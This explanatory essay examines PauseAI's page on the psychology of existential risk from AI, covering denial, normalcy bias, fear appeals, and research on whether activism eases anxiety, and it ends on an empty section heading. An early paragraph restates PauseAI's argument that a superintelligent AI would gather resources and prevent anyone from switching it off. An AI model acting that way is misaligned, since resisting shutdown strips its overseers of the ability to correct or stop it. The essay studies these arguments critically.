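# PauseAI on the psychology of existential risk, and activism as a way of coping

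## What PauseAI's page says about fear, denial and action

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful general AI systems until developers can prove such systems safe and place them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer and software entrepreneur, founded it in 2023 after several years of reading about AI safety, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him. PauseAI's *FAQ* describes a community of volunteers and local groups with a non-profit organisation to coordinate them. PauseAI's list of milestones includes protests outside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in thirteen countries in May 2024, and outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership, as da Rui and Fournes note in a post on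 behalf of the international organisation.

The movement's central concern is existential risk, or x-risk, from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* argues that an AI far more intelligent than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. It would not need to hate people to harm them, just as humans destroy animals' habitats without hating the animals.

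Coping is whatever a person does, in thought or action, to manage a threat or the distress it causes. Psychologists commonly distinguish problem-focused coping, which means trying to change the threat itself, from emotion-focused coping, which means changing how the threat feels, through distraction, acceptance or denial. A volunteer who lobbies a member of parliament about AI is using problem-focused coping. Denial means refusing to accept a threat because accepting it would hurt. Compartmentalisation means accepting the threat intellectually while keeping it away from one's feelings and daily decisions. A researcher who expects extinction within ten years but pays into a pension exactly as before is probably compartmentalising.

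People in PauseAI have held that bad news is easier to believe when something can be done about it, that activism relieves distress, and that organised groups keep fear from turning desperate. PauseAI's web page on the subject, *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, contains little of this. Its unnamed author takes the danger as established and asks why so few people respond to it. The stated aim is to help campaigners become more "convincing, effective and empathetic".

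### Hard to bring up, hard to believe

PauseAI's page begins with embarrassment. When a reporter first raised existential risk in the White House, people laughed, and laughter makes the next person less willing to ask. Professionals fear for their reputations. Politicians avoid a technical subject where they could easily make a mistake. People who speak up may be called racists, cultists or participants in a conspiracy by big technology companies to hype up AI. PauseAI calls these accusations ridiculous but asks readers not to get angry, because the accusers may be frightened and it is easier to dismiss a messenger than to take in the message.

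Scientific American's *We’ve Hit Peak Denial. Here’s Why We Can’t Turn Away from Reality* makes the same point about denial in general. Its examples of messengers whom people attacked to preserve their own peace of mind include the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the environmentalist Rachel Carson. We know in hindsight that both were right, but people also dismiss messengers who turn out to be wrong.

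The longest part of the page is about belief. It opens with normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate a possible disaster and assume that life will go on as usual. The author states that about 80% of people show symptoms of it during disasters, and gives the evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 as an example. Survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving, some waited half an hour, and around 1,000 shut down their computers first. The 9/11 passage comes from "The frozen calm of normalcy bias", a 2013 article on the website io9.

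The 80% figure is hard to trace to any measurement of normalcy bias. It most likely comes from *How to Get Out Alive*, a Time magazine article by the journalist Amanda Ripley (2005). Ripley sorts people in disasters into three groups: 10 to 15% stay calm and act efficiently, another 15% or less lose control, and the rest do very little, "stunned and bewildered" in the words of the psychologist John Leach. That leaves at least 70% in the last group, which could plausibly have been rounded to 80%. But freezing isn't necessarily normalcy bias, since a person who freezes in a burning aircraft may understand the danger. Ripley discusses normalcy bias separately and gives no percentage for it.

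The 9/11 figures come from the same article and are better supported. Ripley took them from early findings of NIST, the US standards institute that investigated the disaster. Its final report in September 2005 gives medians rather than an average. Half of the north tower's survivors had started to leave within 3 minutes, and half of those on the floors just below the impact had started within 5. A six-minute average is compatible with these medians, because a few very long delays can raise an average well above the median. The number of computers is also about right. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, 2005), a presentation of the same investigation, reports that 6% of north-tower survivors shut down a computer before leaving. The same share of the roughly 15,400 survivors of both towers would be a little over 900 people. A separate Columbia University survey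 of 1,444 evacuees found 8%, according to Newsday's *What delayed people from leaving the Twin Towers*.

The evidence on what these people were thinking fits the page less well. In the north tower, Averill reports, 70% talked to others before leaving, 46% gathered belongings and 30% helped someone; only 3% continued working. About 41% thought their lives were in danger from the first moment, and 52% thought so a little later. More than nine in ten survivors of each tower had started to leave before the second aircraft struck, 16 minutes after the first. In the south tower, people who sensed danger were more likely to look for more information, which delayed them, so some of the delay came from alarm. NIST also records that, shortly before the second impact, an announcement in that tower told occupants to return to their offices, and people who stayed because of those instructions are a poor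 example of individual bias.

The page's other disaster is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had predicted it and tried to prevent it, but managers did not want to believe him. PauseAI attributes such refusals to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information clashes with what they already believe. X-risk clashes with the comfortable beliefs that technology stays under control, that capable people are in charge and that one's children will grow old. A person can remove the discomfort by revising those beliefs, but it is much easier to find another reason why scientists are sounding the alarm, such as money, attention or membership of a cult.

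The page then lists other obstacles. Nobody can observe an extinction and learn from it, and the author concedes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. People like to think humanity is special, and they have learned from films to expect a hero and a happy ending. New technology has also mostly been good for them.

The author then discusses death and names two coping mechanisms, denial and compartmentalisation, the only ones on the page. The author writes that both protect people from pain but can also keep them from responding to a threat. Someone in denial rejects the argument, whereas someone who compartmentalises may accept all of it and change nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* suggests that the taste for abstract thought that lets some people recognise the risk early may also stop them from feeling it.

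Researchers who build AI have an extra reason to resist the idea that it is a threat. The page quotes an interview in which AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that it is very hard for the ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous, and that he had probably not wanted to think about it. This is the page's best evidence for denial because Bengio is describing his own mind, but he is only one person, and he was looking back after changing his view.

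### Hard to understand, hard to act on

The short section on understanding is mostly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what people want. Newcomers tend to propose a stop button, Asimov's laws of robotics, or raising the AI like a child, and it takes time to see why specialists find these answers inadequate. People also imagine AI as a kind of person and expect a very intelligent one to be wise and kind. Specialists make the subject harder to understand by writing in jargon.

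People who get past all this may still do nothing. The author argues that people evolved to fear heights and large animals, and a superintelligent AI resembles neither. People also judge what is normal by what their friends and online feeds discuss, which is rarely AI risk.

PauseAI's page discusses scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the number of victims. It argues that a 1% chance of all 8 billion people dying, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths, is rationally as important as the certain death of 80 million people.

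The arithmetic is correct, but the equivalence depends on the unstated assumption that badness is proportional to deaths and that a risk counts for exactly its probability times the harm. Suppose the badness of $n$ deaths is $n^a$. The 1% risk then has badness $0.01 \times (8\text{ billion})^a$, and the certain loss has badness $0.01^a \times (8\text{ billion})^a$. The two are equal only when $a = 1$. With $a = 1/2$, which is one way to model scope insensitivity, the certain loss is ten times as bad as the gamble. With $a$ above 1, the gamble is worse, and counting the future generations that extinction would prevent, which the author sets aside, makes it worse still. The example therefore shows what follows from proportionality, but gives readers who don't already accept that assumption no reason to do so.

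For listeners who remain unmoved, PauseAI suggests making the risk personal by telling them that humanity is their friends, their family and themselves, and that "All the people you care about will die." *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists two barriers, among others, to engaging with extinction messages: people avoid thoughts about mortality, and they find nothing in the messages that they can relate to themselves. This is close to PauseAI's diagnosis, but the paper's remedy is different. In its test with 1,063 respondents, which Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* summarises, existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. The test doesn't show whether existential risk did poorly because of denial, disbelief or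 greater concern about nearer things.

### What the page offers someone in distress

Only two passages, totalling about 140 of the page's roughly 2,500 words, describe the feelings of a person who has accepted the danger. In the first, the author admits to feeling stressed and anxious while writing, partly from fear of the end of the world and partly from the pressure to do something about it. The author adds that such stress can motivate or paralyse. The second compares losing hope to getting a cancer diagnosis, in that you face dying sooner than you wanted and a problem too big for you.

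The author replies with a few lines of encouragement under the heading "But you can help!", saying that writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a community is not that hard, that these actions have a real impact, and that there can still be "hope and very rewarding work to do". The page ends with an invitation to join PauseAI. This is a recommendation of problem-focused coping, although the author doesn't use that term and reserves "coping" for things that prevent action. The word "rewarding" hints that activism might make people feel better, but the author doesn't promise this. The page doesn't mention burnout, rest, or when to see a doctor or therapist. It gives campaigners advice on making an indifferent person feel the danger. Apart from campaigning, it offers almost no advice on what that person should do with the feeling afterwards.

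An earlier version of PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* contained one more piece of advice. The page is undated, but its text suggests the second half of 2023, because the author describes AI companies as silent about the risk "up until very recently (May 2023)" and writes that most of the population had first heard of it in the past year. PauseAI keeps its website in a public repository, and the hosting company Netlify builds a preview copy of the site for each edit that contributors propose. Previews 79 and 150 preserve older versions of the page. Preview 79 already has the passages on stress and hopelessness and the closing call, in nearly the same words as now. It has nothing on normalcy bias, cognitive dissonance, innate fear or social surroundings, so the 80% and the 9/11 figures are later additions.

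Copy 150 of PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* adds the passage on social surroundings. In that copy, the passage ends by suggesting that anyone who cares about AI risk can use their "monkey brain" in their favour by being active in a local or online community. A copy from January 2026 keeps the passage but drops the suggestion. The suggestion was a tip for staying motivated more than a treatment for despair, but it was the only place where the author recommended company for its effect on the person who joins.

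The additions left the surrounding 2023 wording unchanged, and one argument is now dated as a result. The author disputes the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to attract money, saying that they hardly mentioned it until May 2023. By September 2026, the technology blogger Nathan Hamiel could point to an Anthropic employee who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hamiel (2026) argues in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that the companies welcome such talk because it makes their products sound powerful.

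### An explanation that works in both directions

No one appears to have published a review of the page. Its weakest point is its account of denial, because explaining why someone disbelieves a claim does not show that the claim is true. Calling a sceptic's disbelief denial assumes that the threat is real and that pain, rather than some argument, keeps the sceptic from accepting it. For the first assumption, the author only asserts that "AI is in fact dangerous" and calls this the correct explanation for the warnings. For the second, the author offers Bengio's testimony and otherwise conjecture.

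If the conjecture is right, fear would lead most people to deny the risk whether or not it was real. Their denial would then not be evidence for or against the risk, and we would have to estimate the probability of extinction from other arguments.

Critics also explain belief in AI risk psychologically, sometimes citing the same causes that PauseAI cites for disbelief. PauseAI says fiction makes people doubt the danger because stories end happily, while Hamiel says watching many films about murderous robots makes people think such robots are likely. If fiction can explain both belief and disbelief, its influence isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. PauseAI attributes the refusal to worry to attachment to normal life, whereas *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes fear of AI to status quo bias, the tendency to overvalue what one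 already has. PauseAI also thinks indifferent friends keep people calm, but Hamiel thinks like-minded friends keep them frightened, and he presents the belief as an illness by using the word "psychosis" in his title. Some people who fear AI have themselves wondered whether their group feeds a shared obsession, or whether they want the danger to be real because it would give their work cosmic importance.

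The assumption of normality is not always a mistake, either. As the commenter on *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* observes, it persists because it usually works. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post which holds that biases do impair judgement of the risk, warns that many of the classic bias experiments failed to replicate and sets out to use only those that did. PauseAI's page makes no such selection. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) offers evidence that people reason badly when dividing resources among several existential risks to give humanity the best chance of surviving them all. But that mistake concerns how to handle risks people already accept, and someone who doubts that AI is one of them may not be making a mistake.

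One of PauseAI's two possible replies is the page's tone. The author tells campaigners that people who use these coping mechanisms "are not doing it on purpose, and they are not stupid", that everyone does it to some extent, and that doubters have probably not seen the same information. This makes for better conversations, and the last point even allows that someone can disbelieve without being in denial, but the tone does not address the logic.

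The better reply is that PauseAI argues for the risk elsewhere and wrote this page for people already convinced by those arguments. PauseAI's *Learn why AI safety matters* lists the other pages. The PauseAI FAQ gives estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome from superintelligent AI. AI safety researchers' estimates average 30% and range from 2% to 97%, while those of AI researchers in general have a mean of 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI concedes that both groups are self-selected, the first towards worry and the second towards optimism. A sceptic can dispute all of this on its merits. But PauseAI does not fully separate these arguments from its psychological claims. In the same FAQ, it attributes much of the remaining disbelief to fear, and on its extinction page it says that people are prone to denial when something threatens their existence. Both pages link to the psychology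 page, so doubters still weighing the evidence also find doubt explained as fear or denial.

Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, has been more even-handed in conversation. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* is a dialogue between Meindertsma and Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with AI safety researchers. They begin by warning that they are both "AI doomers" and see the psychology through that lens, then discuss why a person might become a doomer as well as why a person might dismiss the danger.

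## Grief and the step from belief to action in Meindertsma's account

Meindertsma thought about AI safety for about seven years before it frightened him. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he recalls finding the topic abstract but very interesting. He didn't expect the danger to arrive in his lifetime, and he thought fixing it was somebody else's problem. He told Ivanov in their dialogue that he had decided during those years not to work on safety, and that he now regrets it.

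Meindertsma's feelings changed around March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He calls the change "internalising", meaning that he came to feel, and not only think, that AI could kill him and his family. He partly caused it by picturing how things could go wrong in his life, which made the danger "very, very personal". He then cried every few days for about two months. He was still crying every other day when Morgan Meaker interviewed him for the WIRED profile *Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction* (2023). He told Meaker that each goodbye to his parents or friends felt as if it could be the last.

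Looking back, Meindertsma calls this a process of grief, like that of a patient who gets a terrible diagnosis, denies it, looks for a way out and eventually has to come to terms with it. The comparison fits his feelings better than the evidence, because a diagnosis usually rests on tests, and doctors know what happened to earlier patients with the same disease. Nobody has such a record for superintelligent AI, and Meindertsma himself says there are "huge error bars" on how fast AI will advance.

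Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, said his own worry about AI felt more like anxiety, since people feel sad about what they have accepted as lost and anxious about what they might lose. Meindertsma answered that he felt mostly sadness and didn't think he felt anxiety. This is a little surprising, because he founded a movement that holds the loss is preventable. But he told Ivanov that the danger had become "really scary" and that anxiety was now the most appropriate reaction, so he may be using these words loosely.

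Meindertsma discussed internalising with Sarah in *Joep Meindertsma on founding PauseAI and strategies for communicating AI risk*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid. When Existential Risk Observatory hosted him at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a cultural centre in Amsterdam, it promised ideas on how to "channel your worries" and become an activist.

### Denying the danger, welcoming it or acting

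Meindertsma described three ways of coping to Ivanov. The first is denial, which he thinks is the most common. He has noticed that deniers give different reasons for seeing no danger. Some think powerful AI is far off, some expect it to be well-behaved by default, and others trust that nobody would build it unless it were safe. The second is to welcome the outcome. His example is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who by Meindertsma's account expects AI to become the dominant form of life and thinks this would be good. Sutton may hold this view because he finds the argument convincing, rather than as a way of coping. The third is to try to prevent the danger, as Meindertsma and Ivanov do.

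The list is incomplete. On the podcast, Meindertsma also mentioned people who believe in the danger but would rather not think about it. A commenter on the dialogue with Ivanov had often heard fatalistic replies, including "we deserve it" and "hoping is worse than dying". Someone who means the second would probably not welcome an offer of hope.

Meindertsma's own coping is also more mixed than his list suggests. He told Ivanov, who finds AI safety "a lot of fun", that he doesn't enjoy the work and finds his regular job, building databases, far more fun. He does it out of a sense of responsibility, and feels that he is putting lives at risk if he writes a bad email to a politician. He also wonders about motives he can't see, since he owns a software company that AI may make useless. To function, he has to "stick [his] head in the sand every once in a while". PauseAI's psychology page treats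 such avoidance as an obstacle to action, but it seems to help him keep going.

### Why an available action might help people believe

Meindertsma pictures the mind as a network of thoughts that a new idea can enter only if it fits. If he says he will eat cornflakes tomorrow, people believe him at once. If he says that flying spirits will murder them in their sleep and that nothing can stop it, they resist, because so much else would have to change. His argument about AI, pieced together from the dialogue and the podcast, goes like this:

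1. People resist an idea more strongly when it would force them to change their other beliefs or their behaviour.
2. The idea that AI could kill them implies that they should do something, but most people are not lobbyists, politicians or safety researchers, and they feel powerless.
3. A terrible threat is especially hard to internalise when one has no protection against it, so many people deny it.
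4. The campaign for a pause gives them something to do, such as protesting or writing to a representative.
5. People who hear about the danger and the campaign together are therefore more likely to believe in the danger.

He concludes cautiously that "maybe" people will be more likely to believe. Greenberg supported the third premise with a comparison. Suppose you learn that your favourite clothes shops rely on child labour. You could disbelieve it, tell yourself that the children are better off, feel guilty and keep shopping there, or shop elsewhere. Some people will shop elsewhere because they know how to. Greenberg said that with AI, people don't know what they could do.

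The comparison also reveals a difficulty. A shopper can carry out the whole remedy alone in an afternoon and know that it has worked, in the sense that matters to them. Someone who writes to a representative about AI has done something, but remains just as exposed to the danger unless governments act.

The first and fourth premises are also in tension. If people resist ideas that demand a change in behaviour, giving them a list of things to do makes the demand more explicit. Whether this helps probably depends on how they feel about what is on the list. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested a version of this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, 55% of Republicans accepted a forecast of rising temperatures when it came with a free-market remedy, but only 22% did when the remedy was government regulation. Democrats' beliefs did not differ between the two. So Meindertsma is right that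 a proposed solution can affect belief in a problem, but the effect can go either way. A pause is a very large piece of regulation, so proposing one might make the danger harder to believe for people who dislike regulation.

His own story doesn't follow the order of his argument, because he internalised the danger before he founded PauseAI. He attributes the change to GPT-4 and to what he pictured. He doesn't mention the Future of Life Institute's open letter as a cause, though the idea of a pause was already around after the letter called for one about a week after GPT-4 came out. Ivanov had panic attacks in 2022 after reading a conversation with Google's LaMDA model. Maxime Fournes, a machine learning engineer whom PauseAI later made its chief executive, also became concerned before he joined. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, he took a sabbatical to weigh up his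 options, then joined in November 2023.

Three activists don't represent the public, because people who can believe terrible news without first having a plan may be the ones who become activists. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly write that members of the AI safety community seem unusually able to stay effective while thinking about death. Meindertsma's argument could still be true of everyone else.

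### What research on fear appeals found

Health researchers have for decades studied a closely related idea, the fear appeal, which is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by describing a threat, such as a warning to smokers about lung cancer. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail.

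In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether an action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could take it (self-efficacy). If they believe strongly enough in both, they try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. If not, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

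Meindertsma's third premise is roughly the last of these outcomes. But the model's approach is hard to apply to extinction, because the threat is as severe as possible and nobody is exempt, so a listener would need a great deal of efficacy to balance it. PauseAI can offer plenty of self-efficacy, since almost anyone can write a letter and Meindertsma thinks 99% of people could help in some way. Response efficacy is harder to offer, because the listener has to believe that letters and protests could lead governments to stop some of the richest companies in the world. At the time of the podcast, Meindertsma thought PauseAI's largest protest had drawn perhaps 20 people.

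The largest meta-analysis of fear appeals is *Appealing to Fear* by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), which combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one.

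These numbers support only a weak version of Meindertsma's claim. Warnings that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of those that didn't. But warnings without such a statement still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. If powerlessness usually drove people into denial, those warnings should have had no effect or a negative one.

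A smaller meta-analysis gives more support to the strong version. In *Threatening Communication* (2013), Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok used only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. This is a better test of the interaction Witte proposed, because the 0.43 and 0.21 come mostly from comparing different studies, which may also differ in other ways. However, very few experiments met the criteria, so the result is fragile.

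We can't learn much about extinction from either analysis. Most of the research concerns health, where people who follow the advice usually reduce their own risk. The research also measures whether people do what the message recommends, while Meindertsma's claim is about whether they believe the threat, and a smoker who believes the warnings about cancer may still keep smoking.

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues at least concerned AI. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to do things like sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages drawn at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Existential risk did worst overall, but it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

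The researchers attribute the theme's low overall score partly to terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. That explanation would support Meindertsma's argument, but the test can't confirm it, because a forced ranking puts some theme last even if every message makes people more willing to act. The researchers also didn't compare warnings that offered an action with warnings that didn't, a comparison needed to test his argument. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that stated a risk did better than appeals to consensus, so stating a threat did not in itself put respondents off.

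Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The newspaper reports another Seismic finding, that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI. Yet in various polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say that losing control of AI concerns them. This suggests that many people already half-believe the bad news but don't give it much weight. Meindertsma similarly told Ivanov that getting people to internalise the danger is harder than getting them to understand it.

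Having something to do does not necessarily turn people into activists, because the action may be a private one. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What a warning can do to the listener

Meindertsma told Meaker that his niece had a panic attack after he warned her that AI could cause society to collapse. He was in tears as he described it.

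We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and the fear-appeal research is less reassuring here than it looks. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that fear appeals don't backfire, meaning that the messages don't push attitudes, intentions or behaviour the wrong way. By that measure, a smoker who quits after a week of panic attacks counts as a success. Ivanov sees some of the possible harm among clients who work on AI safety. Some are so anxious that they can't work, which makes them more anxious because they think their work is important. He points out that his clients are a small and biased sample.

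Meindertsma's two months of crying began after he had made the danger personal to himself. PauseAI's page advises campaigners to make it personal for listeners who are unmoved. If this works as well on other people as it did on him, some of them will go through something similar, and they may not be able to respond by founding a movement, as he did.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post from the AI safety research institute MIRI, urges people to say what they believe "loudly and often". It argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so they take the danger more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem ashamed of the belief. The post focuses on being believed and says little about how listeners will feel afterwards.

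A reader of the post, a biomedicine graduate who had followed the subject since 2023, praised the courage but wrote that ordinary people will engage with a post about AI risk and then quickly become disillusioned because they can't influence anything. A PauseAI volunteer replied, as Meindertsma would, that people can do many things. The volunteer claimed to be "very bad at grassroots organizing and lobbying" but had still started a local chapter and had some effect on a representative's office.

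The reader thought this missed the point because people have watched decades of protests achieve little, and can hear only so many dire warnings before they stop listening or become severely depressed and anxious, as the reader had many times. In Witte's terms, the volunteer was offering self-efficacy to someone who lacked response efficacy. The reader proposed starting with problems people can already see, such as job losses and deepfakes, and raising extinction later.

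Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI's international organisation replied that they had once believed this too, but had given it up after trying it. The organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, had shared PauseAI's material, but this brought in nobody. Campaigns about copyright got little attention. This person now wants PauseAI to lead with the threat of extinction in everything it does, even when a protest is about something narrower, such as Google DeepMind breaking its safety commitments. The reply changed the reader's mind slightly.

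The reply is useful evidence about recruitment. It concerns artists and copyright, so it doesn't contradict Seismic's results on jobs and children, but it also doesn't address the reader's depression and anxiety. A frightening warning distresses the listener immediately, while any benefit depends on what the listener then does and whether it works. A risk anywhere near PauseAI's estimates can still be a good reason to warn a politician, or any adult who wants to know, but it is a much weaker reason to keep frightening people who already believe in the risk and can't think of anything more to do.

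Meindertsma's remedy is to pair the warning with an action, which seems sensible given the evidence from health campaigns. But it also tempts campaigners to exaggerate what the action can achieve. The commenter on his dialogue with Ivanov agreed that campaigners should talk about solutions, but worried that the most effective messages contain a trick, because "we can solve this" is more motivating than "we might improve odds slightly", while the second may be closer to the truth. People who join because of the first message may feel deceived when they discover the second.

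## Whether taking part in activism relieves distress

One longtime PauseAI volunteer tells all the others, "Action is the antidote to anxiety." The volunteer reasons that anxiety about a threat tends to fall once you act on the threat, "because you are happening to it rather than the reverse". This claim is about how activists feel, and it could be true even if their protests had no effect on AI companies.

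The volunteer posted the advice on LessWrong in reply to a user, sam, who had described in *sam's shortform* nightmares and constant rumination about being dead within five years. Until a few weeks earlier, sam had kept the fear away mostly with reasons why language models would not scale to superintelligence, but those reasons had stopped working on sam's "emotional brain".

The rest of the advice is more careful than the slogan. The volunteer begins by saying that normal mental health advice, including the usual tools for anxiety and grief, still works because nobody can emotionally grasp the end of the world. The volunteer also says that people should listen to professionals and to those who love them. Anyone who is in an acute crisis, or whose activism is unsustainable, is advised to put getting well first, and told that others will carry on the work in the meantime. The volunteer adds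 that not everyone responds the same way.

The volunteer reports mixed results. They describe being "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't", although the anxiety is now about talking to people and preparing presentations rather than the end of the world. They also say they have done a lot of "processing", so action may not explain all of the improvement.

Their history complicates the claim further. Their fear of extinction grew for about a year from March 2023, while they were already donating, helping with AI safety projects and volunteering online for PauseAI. Then one evening they broke down sobbing in the shower, feeling that the world was going to end and that they weren't doing enough to stop it. They founded a local group, PauseAI Phoenix, on their own and started by handing out flyers because that seemed hard to get wrong even with social anxiety. They expected mockery,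 but almost everyone was nice and they had fun.

So anxiety rose during a year of action, and relief came only after a different kind of action. Perhaps action helps only when it involves other people, or when it is enough to ease the guilt of holding back. The relief may also have come with time. Someone else in the thread, who didn't mention any activism, had been shaken by an April 2022 post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and said that the prospect of extinction stopped feeling raw almost exactly 18 months later. If such fear often fades within a year or two, people who join a movement when they are most frightened will usually feel better later, whatever they do there.

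### What people found at PauseCon

Another person who replied in the thread, mofeien, had felt very anxious about AI three years earlier, then disconnected from the subject emotionally, "which helped". More recently, mofeien decided to do something about the danger, and the anxiety came back more viscerally than before. Rereading the essay series *Replacing Guilt* and talking to people in person kept it from becoming despair. Those conversations were at an evening for friends at home and at PauseCon, PauseAI's conference, where many attendees were calm and wanted to act.

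In this account, avoiding the subject relieved the anxiety, returning to it brought the anxiety back, and being with other people made it bearable. This somewhat supports going to PauseCon if you have already decided to work on AI risk, but not taking up the work to feel calmer.

A MIRI employee attended PauseAI US's PauseCon in Washington in 2026, in a personal capacity, and came away full of "hope and pride". Participants made signs, practised lobbying, met congressional staff and protested at the Capitol. One young man went into his representative's office with his hands shaking and came out proud. Few outsiders noticed the protest, but the attendee thought it helped participants see themselves as people who stand up together. The event seems to have lifted participants' spirits without any visible political result, though both accounts come from people who chose to attend and wrote about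 it within weeks.

### Why action might help

The volunteer attributes the relief to a sense of control. Sarah Lowe, a psychologist at Yale who studies climate anxiety, suggests in Medical Xpress' *Collective action helps young adults deal with climate change anxiety* (2022) that activists feel less hopeless and isolated because they can talk through their fears with others who share them. Activism may also give meaning to a life that the threat had made seem pointless.

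Activism may also relieve distress through exposure, the method in which therapists have patients face a feared situation until they learn that it is safe. This explanation fits the flyering in Phoenix well, since the volunteer learned there that strangers are mostly kind, but flyering can't teach anyone that superintelligent AI is safe. Finally, activism may be a distraction, because a person worrying about an upcoming presentation has less time to worry about extinction.

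These explanations lead to different advice. Someone who needs control could write to a politician alone at home, while someone who needs company might do just as well in a support group that does no lobbying. If activism helps mainly by distracting people, the activity needn't concern AI. One person in sam's thread got over a summer of terror about nuclear war partly by getting busy with other things, and recommended gardening. Others recommended accepting death, spending more time with family, or seeking medical help if the fear became unbearable.

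### What research on climate activists found

No published study appears to have measured whether activism relieves distress among AI activists. The closest research is on climate anxiety, meaning persistent worry about climate change that can disrupt sleep, concentration, work and relationships.

The best-known study is the one behind Lowe's comments, *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022). It surveyed 284 students in the United States, aged 18 to 35, once each in late 2020. The students reported their symptoms of climate anxiety, depression and general anxiety, and how often they had taken part in 18 kinds of climate activism before the pandemic, such as joining a protest or organising a petition.

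The researchers asked whether activism acts as a buffer, meaning that climate anxiety is less strongly linked to depression in activists than in other people. They found this for one kind of climate anxiety, which covers symptoms such as rumination, nightmares and crying. Each extra point on a five-point scale of these symptoms was associated with a depression score 3.3 points higher on a 24-point scale among students who did little activism, and 0.9 points higher among those who did a lot. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

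This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it was the only significant result among eight such tests, which covered two kinds of climate anxiety, individual and collective action, and depression and general anxiety. Its p-value was 0.037, and it explained an additional 1.3% of the variation in depression. If there were no buffering, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The real figure is probably somewhat lower because the tests overlap, but the finding needs replication. Activism didn't buffer general anxiety, the outcome closest to the volunteer's slogan.

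Schwartz and colleagues also found no significant relationship between activism and either depression or general anxiety, although Public Health Post's *Do More, Worry Less* says that climate activists reported fewer symptoms of major depression. Yale Daily News' *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety* reports Lowe saying that the results provide evidence that collective activism could potentially be used as a form of treatment, which also goes beyond the data. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't show this, and point out that distress may reduce people's capacity for collective action.

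If distressed activists are more likely to quit, activism can seem to relieve distress even when it doesn't. Suppose 200 people are worried about AI and half of them are badly distressed. A random 100 become activists, 50 of them distressed, and activism has no effect on anyone's feelings. Over the next year, 30 of the distressed activists and 10 of the calm ones quit. A survey then finds that 20 of the 60 remaining activists are distressed, or 33%. Among the 140 other people, who now include the quitters, 80 are distressed, or 57%. The rate is about two-fifths lower among activists only because more of the distressed ones quit.

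Fear also drives people to take up activism. In *The responsibility of communicating difficult truths about climate influenced societal disruption*, Kieft (2021) reviewed the psychological literature on climate distress, found little evidence that it paralyses people, and reported that more anxious people tend to do more for the environment. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* links climate anxiety in the UK to a greater likelihood of activism. If anxious people are more likely to join, activists will look worse off than other people even if activism helps them.

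That may partly explain the results of *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*. The young adults who were more engaged in activism worried more about the climate and had worse mental health, even though they were more confident in what they and their group could achieve. The paper suggests that constant preoccupation with the crisis has psychological costs. The results would be evidence against the idea that a sense of control calms people, but the activists may have been more distressed to begin with.

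### Following activists for a year

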